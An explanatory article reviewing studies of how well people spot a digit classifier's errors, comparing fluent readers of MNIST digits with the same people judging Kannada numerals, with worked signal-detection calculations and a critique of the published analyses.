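# How domain expertise changes the way people detect a machine-learning classifier's errors

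## What does it mean for a person to debug a classifier?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into junk and not junk, and a medical classifier might sort scans into those that show a tumour and those that don't. All classifiers make mistakes, called misclassifications, in which the assigned class differs from the true one. When the outputs matter, someone often has the job of checking them for errors.

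It seems natural for the person debugging a classifier to know the subject, since a radiologist ought to spot a misread scan more often than a patient would. Researchers call skill in the model's task "domain expertise" and have tried to measure how much it helps. The best-known series of experiments compares handwritten digits, which nearly every adult reads fluently, with numerals from the Kannada script of southern India, which the same adults cannot read.

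In a classifier debugging task, people look at a model's outputs, some right and some wrong, and judge which are which. The outputs might be labels for images from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images, each showing one handwritten digit from 0 to 9. A digit classifier assigns each image one of ten labels, and many models get more than 99% of them right. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) shows one of the failures, a handwritten 6 that the model labels 0. Anyone who looks at the image can see that it is a 6 and that the label is wrong.

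### Judging, diagnosing, repairing

The word "debugging" suggests more than noticing errors. A programmer who debugs a program notices a bad result, traces it to a cause and then changes the code. In the case of the misread 6, a person can see the error at a glance. The model returned a 0 because its training data contain 0s that look a lot like this 6. A repair might mean collecting more 6s of the same shape and training the model again. Participants in a classifier debugging task only notice the errors. Ford and colleagues describe their participants as performing a judgement task, not debugging a running system.

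In an earlier paper, *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) considered programs that learn from one person's own data, as spam filters do. They argued that the specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot fix every user's copy, and that only the user can say whether an output is correct. In their first study, nine students with no experience of machine learning read transcripts in which each segment carried a label such as "Seeking Information" or "Information Lost". The researchers told them that a computer had assigned the labels, but a researcher had assigned them by hand and the team had then changed 30% of them at random. To debug the labels, the students judged each one, fixed those they thought wrong and explained their reasoning.

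In a second study, 74 people used a working prototype that let them correct labels and explain which words or phrases should count towards a label. In one of the four versions the researchers built, users' explanations made the program significantly more accurate than their corrected labels alone would have, by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. The other three versions showed no significant improvement, and many of the changes did more harm than good, so knowing the right label evidently isn't enough to know which change will make the model predict it.

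The same group's later prototype, described in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), did better. It sorted messages into folders, showed the words behind each prediction and let users adjust the importance of those words. Users' understanding of the system rose by 52%, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a conventional learning system. The designers still insisted that users be able to undo any correction, since they can make a model worse.

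Two small studies introduced digits to this line of work, though neither used quite the task described above. In *Training De-Confusion*, Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018) looked for errors in the training labels, the answers from which a model learns. They put 3,330 wrong labels into MNIST, trained a classifier on the result, and used its disagreements with the labels to pick out about 4,000 suspicious images. Ten participants (Ford and colleagues later gave the number as nine) then had 15 minutes to correct the labels. On average they changed 2,902 labels, only 27.5 of them wrongly, and reduced the number of bad labels to 477. They corrected so many in that time partly because the interface grouped similar images and let them relabel many at once, but the study had no comparison group working without it.

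Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether a model's mistakes looked reasonable to people. Their software altered images until a model misread them as a chosen wrong digit. Eleven people each saw 30 altered images, without the original label, and typed the two digits they thought a sensible classifier would be most likely to return, or "N/A" if nothing fitted. A mistake counted as reasonable if the person found the model's answer plausible or the image unreadable. On MNIST, 26% of an ordinary model's mistakes counted as reasonable, against 41.8% for a model trained with a penalty for large changes in output when the image changed slightly. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The study also reveals little about how people catch errors, because participants weren't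 shown the model's label and asked to accept or reject it. Kenny, Ford and Keane later asked far more people to do this in their digit experiments.

### What kind of expert?

At least three kinds of knowledge could help a person debug a classifier, and people use the word "expert" for all of them. Domain expertise is skill at reading whatever the model handles, such as digits or scans. Knowledge of machine learning means understanding how models learn and where they tend to fail. Experience with the particular system comes from watching it, which might teach a person that it has trouble with round-bottomed 6s.

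Knowledge of the subject matter and knowledge of the system are easily separated. Only two of the ten people in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues had any experience with neural networks, but all ten improved the data substantially, because the task required the ability to read numbers. The 2010 transcript study shows that knowledge of a system can change within a single session. At the start, almost all of its nine students assumed that the program looked for single keywords. After less than half an hour with explanations of the program's supposed reasoning, seven believed that it also used the order of words or segments, though nothing suggests that they had become better at reading transcripts.

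Domain expertise alone may protect a person from a bad output. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 survey, describes a hypothetical classifier that decides which patients need urgent heart surgery and gives a misleading explanation for its choice. Doctors could check the explanation against their medical knowledge, which patients lack. This thought experiment is not evidence, but it illustrates the hypothesis that the digit studies test. In practice, organisations may want several kinds of expert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests that domain experts evaluate individual outputs while developers monitor technical performance against benchmarks.

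### Why digits?

Experts are expensive to recruit, but studies can avoid this problem by using digits. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) treat ordinary English-speaking adults as deep experts in the numerals they have read since early childhood. A researcher can recruit a hundred such experts online. The same people are novices with Kannada numerals, which Ford and Keane also used, so researchers don't need a separate group of novices who might differ from the experts in age or education.

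The other attraction is that people rarely dispute what a digit is. Researchers studying error detection need to know which outputs were errors, and in many real oversight jobs people disagree about that. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews. Suppose its provider defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups. If the employer's reviewer doesn't have to accept that definition, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an output was an error, and no experiment could score them.

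Even digit labels can be wrong or ambiguous. In MNIST, Bäuerle and colleagues found an obvious 3 labeled as a 5, and some 1s and 7s that are almost impossible to tell apart, perhaps because Americans and Europeans write them differently. When they checked their expert participants' apparent labeling errors, they found that many were correct changes to labels that had been wrong in the original dataset.

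A more awkward problem is that digit classifiers make so few errors that researchers have to gather misclassifications from several training runs and show them at unnatural rates. Ford and Keane's model was about 96% accurate, but 43% of the outputs participants saw were wrong. Ford and colleagues varied the share of errors from 3% to 60%. A person who has just seen several errors in a row may well start looking for the next one, unlike somebody checking a system that almost always works.

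### What the studies measure

For the main measure, participants see the image with the model's label and rate how far they agree that the classification is correct, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). People who detect errors well give high ratings to correct outputs and low ratings to wrong ones. But a mean of 3 for the wrong outputs could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half were certain the model erred and half were certain it didn't. Ford and Keane therefore also sorted the ratings into categories. They counted a 4 or 5 as identifying the output as correct, a 1 or 2 as identifying it as an error, and a 3 as neither.

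In some of the studies, participants also rate how reasonable a classification was, on the same five-point scale. Ford and colleagues came to doubt this question because people seemed to interpret "reasonable" in quite different ways.

Response time is a second, rough measure. In Ford and Keane's experiment, it covers all the time a participant spent on a page looking at the digit, looking at the similar training images that the researchers supplied as an explanation, and giving two ratings. A slow response might mean that the digit was hard to read or that the explanation was hard to understand.

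After the last item, participants fill in questionnaires about trust and satisfaction, with eight questions each. One trust question is whether the system can do the task better than a novice human. This concerns the whole system, which Ford and colleagues call a "global" test, as opposed to a "local" test of one output. A person's local and global judgments can differ. Someone might find it forgivable to mistake a particular 6 for a 0, but still refuse to rely on a system that does so one time in five. A reviewer can also judge ten outputs perfectly and still estimate poorly how the model will perform on the next ten thousand.

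### Separating skill from suspicion

A person who catches more of a model's errors than someone else may be better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or may just object more often. Ratings and percentages of errors caught mix the two. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, measures them separately. Gaube and colleagues use it to describe how people monitor AI systems in general. In their account, overseers gather evidence of a problem until they have enough to step in.

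In a debugging task the "signal" is a wrong output. Each judgement then has four possible outcomes.

| | Person calls it wrong | Person accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is right** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the person flags as wrong. Both rates are needed, because a person who flags every output has a hit rate of 100%. Accuracy alone can also mislead. The digit model that Bäuerle and colleagues trained on the original MNIST was right 99.3% of the time, so a reviewer who approved every output without looking would also be right 99.3% of the time while catching no errors.

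The theory supposes that every output gives the viewer some evidence that it is wrong. A neat 6 labelled 6 gives very little and a neat 6 labelled 0 gives a great deal, but smudged and ambiguous digits fall in between, so the evidence from right and wrong outputs overlaps. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the standard version, in which the evidence from right outputs forms one bell curve and the evidence from wrong outputs forms another of the same width. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the person cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The criterion, c, describes how much evidence the person needs before objecting.

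Both come from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point below which that proportion of the area under a standard bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is roughly 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is roughly −1.

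The formulas follow from placing the centre of the right-output curve at 0 and the centre of the wrong-output curve at d′, and assuming that the person objects whenever the evidence passes some cut-off k. Then z(false-alarm rate) equals −k, and z(hit rate) equals d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second gives d′. Multiplying their sum by −1/2 gives c = k − d′/2, which is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the two centres. So c is positive for a person who is reluctant to object and negative for one who objects readily.

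In an invented example, Maria, Tom and Ines each check the same 100 digit labels, 50 of which are wrong. Maria flags 40 of the wrong labels and 5 of the right ones, so her hit rate is 0.80 and her false-alarm rate is 0.10. The z values of these rates are 0.84 and −1.28, so her d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 and her c is −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

| | Wrong labels flagged (of 50) | Right labels flagged (of 50) | d′ | c |
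|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 40 | 5 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Tom | 45 | 10 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Ines | 40 | 25 | 0.84 | −0.42 |

Tom catches more errors than Maria, but he is no better at telling correct classifications from incorrect ones. He objects more readily, and so raises twice as many false alarms. Ines catches as many errors as Maria but is far worse at the task, a difference that counting caught errors would not show. Whether Maria or Tom is the better reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error could kill someone, Tom is the better choice.

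The sign of c depends on what the researcher counts as a signal, so it is easy to misread one study by applying another's conventions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as overseers, treats a flawed recommendation as the signal, so a more negative c means a greater readiness to reject. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, apply the same formulas to a different judgement. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. A hit meant finding a theme that was there, so a negative c means that a person tends to say the theme is present.

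In Benk and Miller's study, participants who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than participants who worked alone, but sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge did not predict their criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices to a recommendation. This goes a little further than their result, because testing it requires a separate comparison of how much a recommendation shifts the criterion in people with more and less knowledge. The participants were also members of the public, not professionals.

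Ford and Keane report ratings and percentages rather than d′, but their categories provide the hits and false alarms needed for the formulas. A rating of 1 or 2 is a hit if the output is wrong and a false alarm if it is right. Fluent readers may never object to a correctly labelled digit, which gives them a false-alarm rate of zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, adjust rates of exactly 0 or 1 before applying the formulas to a test for office workers, where a hit is an error corrected in an AI's draft and a false alarm is a true statement changed. One common adjustment adds half a flag to the count and one output to the total, so 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51, or about 1%.

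## How do fluent digit readers judge a classifier's right and wrong outputs?

People who read digits fluently find most of a digit classifier's outputs easy to judge. They accept almost all of its correct labels and reject most of its wrong ones. Researchers at University College Dublin ran several experiments to see what might change these judgements. They showed some participants only a digit and the model's label, and showed others three digits from the model's training data as well, presented as an explanation. They also varied how many of the labels were wrong.

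### Where the explanations come from

Explanation by example justifies a classifier's output by showing similar cases, much as an estate agent might defend a €300,000 valuation by pointing to three similar houses that sold for about that much. Deciding what counts as similar is hard because some features matter more than others. Location, for example, usually affects the price of a house more than floor space does. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) proposed extracting the importance of each feature from the model. Their "twin system" pairs a neural network, which classifies the image, with a nearest-neighbour search, which finds similar cases in the same training data. The network is accurate but hard to interpret, while the search returns cases that anyone can look at.

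For digits, the process starts with a convolutional neural network, a common type of image model. The network converts the picture into a list of numbers called features, which measure how strongly the picture shows various patterns that the network learned in training. Kenny and Keane's MNIST network had 128 of them. In the simplest design, the network then gives each of the ten digits a score by multiplying every feature x by a weight w and adding up the results, along with a constant b:

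score = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x₁₂₈w₁₂₈ + b

The digit with the highest score becomes the label. Each product in the sum, such as x₁w₁, is one feature's contribution to that label. The software lists the contributions for the new image and for every training image, then finds the three training images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. Participants see these three beside the new image.

Kenny and Keane had to estimate the contributions with a technique called DeepLIFT because their networks had extra layers between the features and the scores. The later version multiplies features by weights directly. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) tested this version on people in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*.

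An invented example shows why the software compares the features' contributions rather than the features themselves. Suppose a network has only three features, which respond to a closed loop, an upper stroke and a slant, with weights of 2, −1 and 0 for the digit 0. (Real features rarely have such clear meanings.) The network has labelled a new image 0, and the software must choose one of two training images to explain why.

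| | Loop | Upper stroke | Slant | Distance by features | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Training image A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Training image B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

B is closer to the new image in its features, mainly because the two have the same slant. But slant has a weight of zero, so it didn't affect the label. A is closer in its contributions, because its loop and upper stroke count towards a 0 in nearly the same way as the new image's.

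To check that contributions capture what a network does, Kenny and Keane let the nearest-neighbour search classify images by itself and counted how often it agreed with the network. On MNIST, it agreed on 99.99% of the test images when it used contributions and 99.62% when it used raw features. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where one test gave 98.4% with contributions and 70.5% with raw features. The researchers had removed the training images that the network got wrong, which raised all the scores, but they report that leaving those images in made no real difference to which method did best. High agreement is good evidence that the examples reflect the network's decision, but, as Kenny and Keane acknowledge, it does not show whether the examples help people.

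Examples found by searching by contributions may not help someone looking for errors. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) point out in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that this search tends to find images that the network puts in the same class as the new one. The participant therefore sees three more 6s when the network correctly labels a 6, but three 0s that look unusually like 6s when it labels a 6 as 0. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (short for explainable AI), argue that such examples show the network's answer to be reasonable given its training. That could help a developer who already knows the label is wrong to find out why. But for a person who is still deciding, all three images are evidence for the wrong answer, and there are no ordinary 6s to compare them with. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert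 Evaluation of Model Predictions*, later tried choosing more typical members of the predicted class to make a mismatch easier to see.

### Explanations made errors look slightly less wrong

Researchers had proposed explanations of this kind for decades but had rarely tested them. Keane and Kenny found in their survey that fewer than 1% of papers on the subject reported a controlled study with users.

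In the first study by Kenny and colleagues, participants judged a model's labels for 30 digits. The model had labelled 24 correctly and 6 wrongly. Participants who saw explanations rated the wrong labels as more correct than those who saw none did, though they still recognised these labels as wrong. Explanations made no difference to ratings of the correct labels.

Ford and colleagues report two further experiments with 349 people in total. Some participants saw three training images with each digit, and others saw no explanation. The share of wrong labels also varied between groups.

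| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 165 | 184 |
| Digits per person | 30 | 25 |
| Error rates | 3%, 30%, 60% | 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% |
| Wrong labels per person | 1, 9 or 18 | 1, 3, 5 or 7 |
| Mean rating of wrong labels, no explanation | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Mean rating of wrong labels, with explanation | 1.82 | 1.40 |

On the five-point agreement scale, explanations raised the rating of wrong labels by 0.20 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second. Correct labels got about 4.7 with or without an explanation.

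These shifts are small and don't establish that explanations cause fluent readers to miss errors. A rise of 0.20 could mean that one person in five moved from 1 to 2, and under the scoring Ford and Keane used later, both ratings count as spotting the error. The same rise would occur if one person in twenty moved from 1 to 5, and those people would have accepted a wrong label. Anyone deciding whether to show explanations to human reviewers would need to know which happened.

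The ratings do not show whether explanations affect only judgements of wrong labels. Correct labels already had a mean rating of 4.7 out of 5, so there was little room for an increase. Explanations may make people slightly more inclined to agree with any label, with the effect visible only where people had disagreed. In signal detection terms, this would be a change in the criterion, with no loss of sensitivity.

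Participants may have had good reason to be swayed. A badly written 6 might really be a 0, and seeing that other people have written 0s in much the same way is a sensible reason to be less sure. In these experiments, though, the labels in question were wrong according to the dataset, so anyone who moved towards the model's answer moved away from the recorded one. Other participants may have been sure that the digit was a 6 but rated the label's correctness 2 instead of 1 because they could see how the mistake came about and found it forgivable.

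Ford and colleagues also excluded four people who had missed errors. This is a common precaution in online studies, since a person who accepts an obviously wrong digit may not be paying attention. But four people can matter in groups this small. About 80 people in the first experiment saw no explanation. If all four excluded people had come from that group and had rated every error 5, including them would have raised its mean by about 0.16 and removed most of the difference between the groups. If they had all come from the other group, the difference would have grown to about 0.35. Neither extreme is likely, and three studies found the same direction of effect. Still, organisations that rely on human checks should worry about fluent readers who accept wrong labels, even through inattention, since that is one way real checks fail.

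The three studies also aren't independent replications, because overlapping teams ran them with digits from the same collection and explanations from the same method. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023), by some of the same researchers, tested 163 people on ImageNet, a large photograph collection in which a model might mistake a leopard for a cheetah. Unlike with digits, examples changed how correct people found the ambiguous classifications only when the software also highlighted the matching parts of the images. The digit result may therefore depend on something about digits, perhaps that a viewer can take in the whole shape at a glance and doesn't need the resemblance pointed out.

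### Why did more errors make each error look better?

In the first experiment, people who saw more wrong labels judged each one to be less wrong on average. The mean rating, where higher means less wrong, was 1.23 for people who saw one wrong label in 30, 1.93 for those who saw nine, and 1.99 for those who saw eighteen.

People may rate errors more leniently when they have seen more of them because they judge each label relative to the others. A lone error among 29 correct labels looks terrible and gets a 1. Someone who has seen eighteen errors may want to distinguish the absurd ones from the understandable ones, and can do that only by giving some of them a 2 or a 3. This leniency is surprising because someone who has already caught eight errors has good reason to suspect the next label and should need less evidence to reject it.

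A simpler explanation may be that the groups saw different errors. In the 3% group, the rating of "wrong labels" is based on a single label. If everyone in the group saw the same one, and it was a clearly written 6 labelled 0, the mean would be very low whatever the error rate. Recruiting more participants would then only give a more precise estimate of how people rate that one label.

The higher average could come from the images themselves, without any change in people's standards. Suppose the image that scored 1.23 was also one of the nine in the 30% group, and that people there gave it the same rating. The other eight would then need a mean of about 2.02 to bring the average up to 1.93, which is plausible because many MNIST digits are sloppy. This explanation also fits the rise of only 0.06 in the mean rating when the number of errors doubled from nine to eighteen. If exposure to errors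 makes people lenient, nearly all of the leniency must set in before the tenth error.

The second experiment partly answers this objection. Participants rated wrong labels 0.31 higher in the 20% group than in the 4% group, and 0.27 higher in the 20% group than in the 12% group, so the 4% and 12% groups differed by only about 0.04. If one glaring image had caused the low rating at 4%, adding two more images should have raised the mean, but it hardly did. Most of the increase came between 12% and 20%, when the number of errors went from three to five.

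But three images are still a small sample. If the 20% group saw the same three errors as the 12% group plus two new ones, the new ones would need to score only about 0.7 points higher than the original three to produce the whole increase, which could happen if both were ambiguous digits.

In Ford and Keane's later study, where 43% of the labels were wrong, fluent readers gave the wrong MNIST labels a mean rating of 2.15. That is higher than the 1.99 in the 60% group, so ratings don't simply rise with the error rate. The comparison is rough because everyone in the later study saw explanations, while the earlier figure averages people who did and didn't. Adjusting for this closes most of the gap and leaves ratings at roughly 2 for any error rate from 30% to 60%.

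The choice of images probably explains a good part of the pattern, though the second experiment suggests that the single-image groups don't explain all of it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing every group the same few wrong labels and varying only the rest. If people still rated the shared errors more leniently after seeing many others, the effect would be real. The finding about explanations is better supported, because people with and without explanations saw the same range of error rates.

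### Trust fell, and explanations did not restore it

Participants also judged the system as a whole. As the error rate rose above 4%, they trusted the classifier less and considered it less correct and less reasonable, even though they were more lenient about each error.

Explanations did not restore people's trust in the model after it made errors. Keane and colleagues summarise the 2021 results in the same way, with explanations improving people's view of the incorrect items but not their view of a model that makes errors. A person who learns that the network confuses certain 6s with certain 0s understands the mistake, but also learns that it will probably happen again, so the explanation gives them little reason to trust the network more.

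However, the questionnaires are a limited guide to what reviewers would do. On the satisfaction scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), people rate how far they agree that an explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail and seems complete. These items are awkward for participants who saw no explanation. Another item, about whether the explanation lets the person judge when to trust the software and when not to, is much closer to what a reviewer needs, but a person could agree with it wholeheartedly and still accept wrong labels.

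Ford and Keane describe the fall in trust as algorithm aversion, which usually refers to people giving up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it does better than they would. The term fits poorly here because someone who can easily read all 25 digits has no reason to rely on a program that gets seven of them wrong, and is right to lose trust in it.

Ford and colleagues suggest that experts may tolerate very few errors from a system that works in their own field. This is reasonable, because experts notice more of the errors and know how easy the task should have been. A person who cannot read the digits might see the same seven mistakes and think well of the program. But the experiments don't establish 4% as the limit of anyone's tolerance. It was the lowest error rate in the second experiment and amounted to one error, while the next group saw three. No group saw a perfect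 classifier, so the experiments can't show whether the first error had already reduced trust.

Research comparing experts with novices provides better evidence for the suggestion. Ford and Keane cite an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) in which domain experts who saw errors at the start trusted the system less than experts who saw correct outputs first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several errors. However, Ford and Keane's own participants did not report significantly different trust in a system that read numerals they didn't know. Regardless of their own skill, people may also be unforgiving about digits because they expect a computer to manage something so simple.

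### Everyone was an expert

The digit studies cannot show which of these possibilities is correct, because all the participants could read digits. The studies compare people who saw explanations with people who didn't, and people who saw many errors with people who saw few.

The most solid finding is that fluent readers rated correct labels about 4.7 and wrong labels below 2, but their fluency may not explain the difference. Some of the errors may have been so blatant that anyone could have caught them by comparing the digit with a printed chart of the numerals, even without being able to read them. The small effect of explanations is just as hard to interpret. Three misleading examples shifted experts' ratings by a fifth of a point or less. Ratings from people who can't read the digits might shift much more, because they would have nothing else to go on, or might not shift at all if they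 couldn't see what the examples had in common. Measuring what fluency contributes requires a comparison with symbols that people can't read, such as Ford and Keane's Kannada numerals.

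## What changes when people judge numerals they cannot read?

People who cannot read a set of numerals still accept most of a classifier's correct labels, but they miss more than half of its errors. Ford and Keane found this by asking 96 people to judge labels for both ordinary digits and Kannada numerals. The same people caught about three-quarters of the errors on ordinary digits.

Ford and Keane recruited adult native English speakers online from the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. They assumed that the participants could not read Kannada, a safe assumption for almost anyone in such a sample.

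### The same people, two sets of numerals

Kannada is the official language of the Indian state of Karnataka and has nearly 60 million speakers, who use its numerals for everyday purposes such as licence plates. The images come from *Kannada-MNIST* (Prabhu, 2019). Prabhu recruited 65 native speakers in Bangalore, who each filled a large sheet with 128 copies of every numeral, then scanned the sheets and cut them into small greyscale images the same size as MNIST's. The dataset also has as many images as MNIST, so researchers can train the same kind of network on either one.

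Ford and Keane trained their network separately on each collection, and it was about 96% accurate on both. They picked 21 labels for each kind of numeral, 12 right and 9 wrong, and every participant judged all 42. Some people began with MNIST and others with Kannada, but the order made no difference to the results.

Before each set, participants saw a chart with the name and average image of every numeral in the set. The researchers also told them that people write these symbols in different ways. Each page then showed a handwritten numeral, the model's label and three training images as an explanation. Participants rated the label and the helpfulness of the explanation, each from 1 to 5. They filled in the trust and satisfaction questionnaires after each set.

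Without the chart, the Kannada half would have been guesswork, because nobody can recognize a *nālku*, the Kannada 4, without having seen one. A person who has seen the chart can compare the two shapes, but still doesn't know how much a handwritten *nālku* can vary before it becomes another numeral. Ford and Keane illustrate this with the Arabic 2. Some people write it with a loop, and English speakers know that the loop doesn't make it an 8, because an 8 is closed at the top and a 2 isn't. They don't know which differences matter in Kannada numerals, so they can't tell whether a symbol that differs from the chart is sloppy handwriting or a different number.

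A second dataset of Prabhu's gives some idea of how much newcomers miss. Eight volunteers in Redwood City, California, many of whom had never seen Kannada numerals, copied them out. A network that correctly classified 97% of the native writers' test images correctly classified only 76% of these copies. Prabhu also used smaller paper and a different scanner, so the handwriting may not be the only cause of the drop. But people who copy an unfamiliar symbol have to guess which details matter, as Ford and Keane's participants did when they judged one.

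### People mostly lost the ability to spot errors

| | MNIST | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of right labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Mean rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels recognised as right | 1,140 of 1,144 (99.7%) | 988 of 1,097 (90%) |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Seconds spent on right labels | 11.54 | 13.26 |
| Seconds spent on wrong labels | 15.38 | 15.43 |
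| Helpfulness of explanations, right labels | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations, wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |

When the numerals were unfamiliar, ratings of right labels fell by about half a point and ratings of wrong labels rose by a full point. The gap between the two shrank from 2.65 points to 1.11. A typical participant spotted about seven of the nine wrong MNIST labels and four of the nine wrong Kannada labels.

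These percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings. Ninety-six people each judged 12 right labels per set, which makes 1,152 judgements, but the counts add up to only 1,144 for MNIST and 1,097 for Kannada. The missing 8 and 55 are presumably ratings of 3. So people rarely gave right labels a neutral rating, even in a script they couldn't read. Ford and Keane don't give the matching counts for wrong labels, which people probably rated neutral more often.

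The average of 3.15 is close to the neutral point, and Ford and Keane interpret it as uncertainty. People also disagreed with each other. Of those who took a side on a wrong Kannada label, 43% rejected it and 57% accepted it.

Ford and Keane also ran a chi-square test on the sorted judgements. They report an association of φ = 0.11 between the type of numeral and correct identification, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. This is surprisingly weak, because a drop from 77% to 43% would give a φ of about 0.35 if the two sets had equal numbers of judgements. The test may therefore have compared something other than accuracy. It also treats each person's 42 judgements as independent. The analysis of mean ratings is better evidence, since it accounts for the same people having judged both sets. It found a large and highly significant difference.

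The response times are harder to interpret. People took longer over wrong labels than right ones, by 3.8 seconds for MNIST and 2.2 seconds for Kannada. Wrong Kannada labels took 15.43 seconds on average, slightly longer than any other kind of label in the experiment, although Ford and Keane write that participants tended to see them as correct and decided this quickly. It would be more defensible to say that people didn't take the extra time that unfamiliar numerals require. They spent 1.7 seconds longer on right labels when the numerals were Kannada, but almost no longer on wrong ones.

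To find out whether people missed errors because they rushed, the researchers would have to compare the time people spent on wrong labels they accepted with the time they spent on wrong labels they rejected. The published averages combine the two. They also cover the whole visit to a page, so a snap decision might not show up in them.

People found explanations most helpful for correctly labelled MNIST digits, where they needed them least. Ford and Keane suggest that people call an explanation helpful when they find the judgement easy. Explanations for wrong Kannada labels received an average helpfulness rating of 3.71, well above the midpoint, although most people who gave a definite judgement on these labels were wrong. The examples beside a wrong label usually show the wrong numeral, and someone who cannot read the script may take them as evidence that the label is correct.

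Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two sets. The recognition rates imply that a typical participant objected to about seven of the 21 MNIST labels and five of the 21 Kannada labels, one of which was actually right, so both systems must have looked bad to participants. Ford and colleagues had already found that trust in a digit classifier falls once more than about 4% of its labels are wrong. If errors were rare, people might well trust a system more when they couldn't read its material and so couldn't see its errors, but this experiment could not have detected that.

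### Were people less able to tell, or less willing to object?

People might miss errors in an unfamiliar script because they can't see them or because they don't feel entitled to object. Estimates of sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) can separate these explanations, but Ford and Keane don't report them. People objected to 4 of 1,144 correct MNIST labels, a false-alarm rate of 0.35%, and to 109 of 1,097 correct Kannada labels, or 9.9%. Their hit rate, the share of incorrect labels they objected to, was 77% for MNIST and 43% for Kannada.

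For MNIST:

d′ = z(0.77) − z(0.0035) = 0.74 − (−2.70) = 3.44

c = −½ (0.74 − 2.70) = 0.98

For Kannada:

d′ = z(0.43) − z(0.099) = −0.18 − (−1.29) = 1.11

c = −½ (−0.18 − 1.29) ≈ 0.73

Sensitivity, the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, was about two thirds lower for Kannada numerals than for MNIST digits. The criterion also fell, but by much less, so people were slightly readier to object to Kannada labels.

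Reluctance to object cannot explain the result. If people could judge Kannada labels as well as MNIST labels, with a d′ of 3.44, and caught only 43% of the errors because they were reluctant to object, they would have objected to about one correct label in 6,500. They actually objected to one in ten.

The difference is easier to understand as a predicted score on another task, in which a person sees one right and one wrong label together and has to pick out the wrong one. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a formula for converting d′ into this score, which is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/√2. The predicted score is 99% for MNIST and 78% for Kannada, while guessing would give 50%. So even people who couldn't read the numerals could often see, with the help of the chart and the examples, that a shape didn't fit.

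The gap between the two d′ values is more certain than the values themselves. The MNIST value depends on only four false alarms, and with twelve it would be about 3.05. Neutral ratings also add some doubt. In Ford and Keane's later study with Kannada numerals, 14% of the judgements in the group given the same kind of explanation counted as neither correct nor mistaken. If a fifth of the ratings of wrong Kannada labels in the original study were neutral, d′ for Kannada would be about 0.9 if neutral ratings counted as acceptance and 1.2 if they counted as objections, both far below the MNIST value.

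These rates also combine the judgements of 96 people, which is a problem. Stanislaw and Todorov advise doing this only when people have similar sensitivity and similar criteria, because a mixture can give a misleading result. For example, if two people each have a d′ of 1.5, but one objects to 2% of correct labels and the other to 30%, their combined rates give a d′ of only about 1.15. The values for Ford and Keane's participants may be too low for the same reason, and calculating d′ separately for each person would be better.

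The formulas also assume two bell curves of equal width. Yes-or-no judgements can't test this assumption, but Stanislaw and Todorov explain that ratings can. A five-point scale has four places to draw the line between accepting and objecting, and each gives its own pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Ford and Keane collected such ratings, but their paper reports only averages and the sorted percentages.

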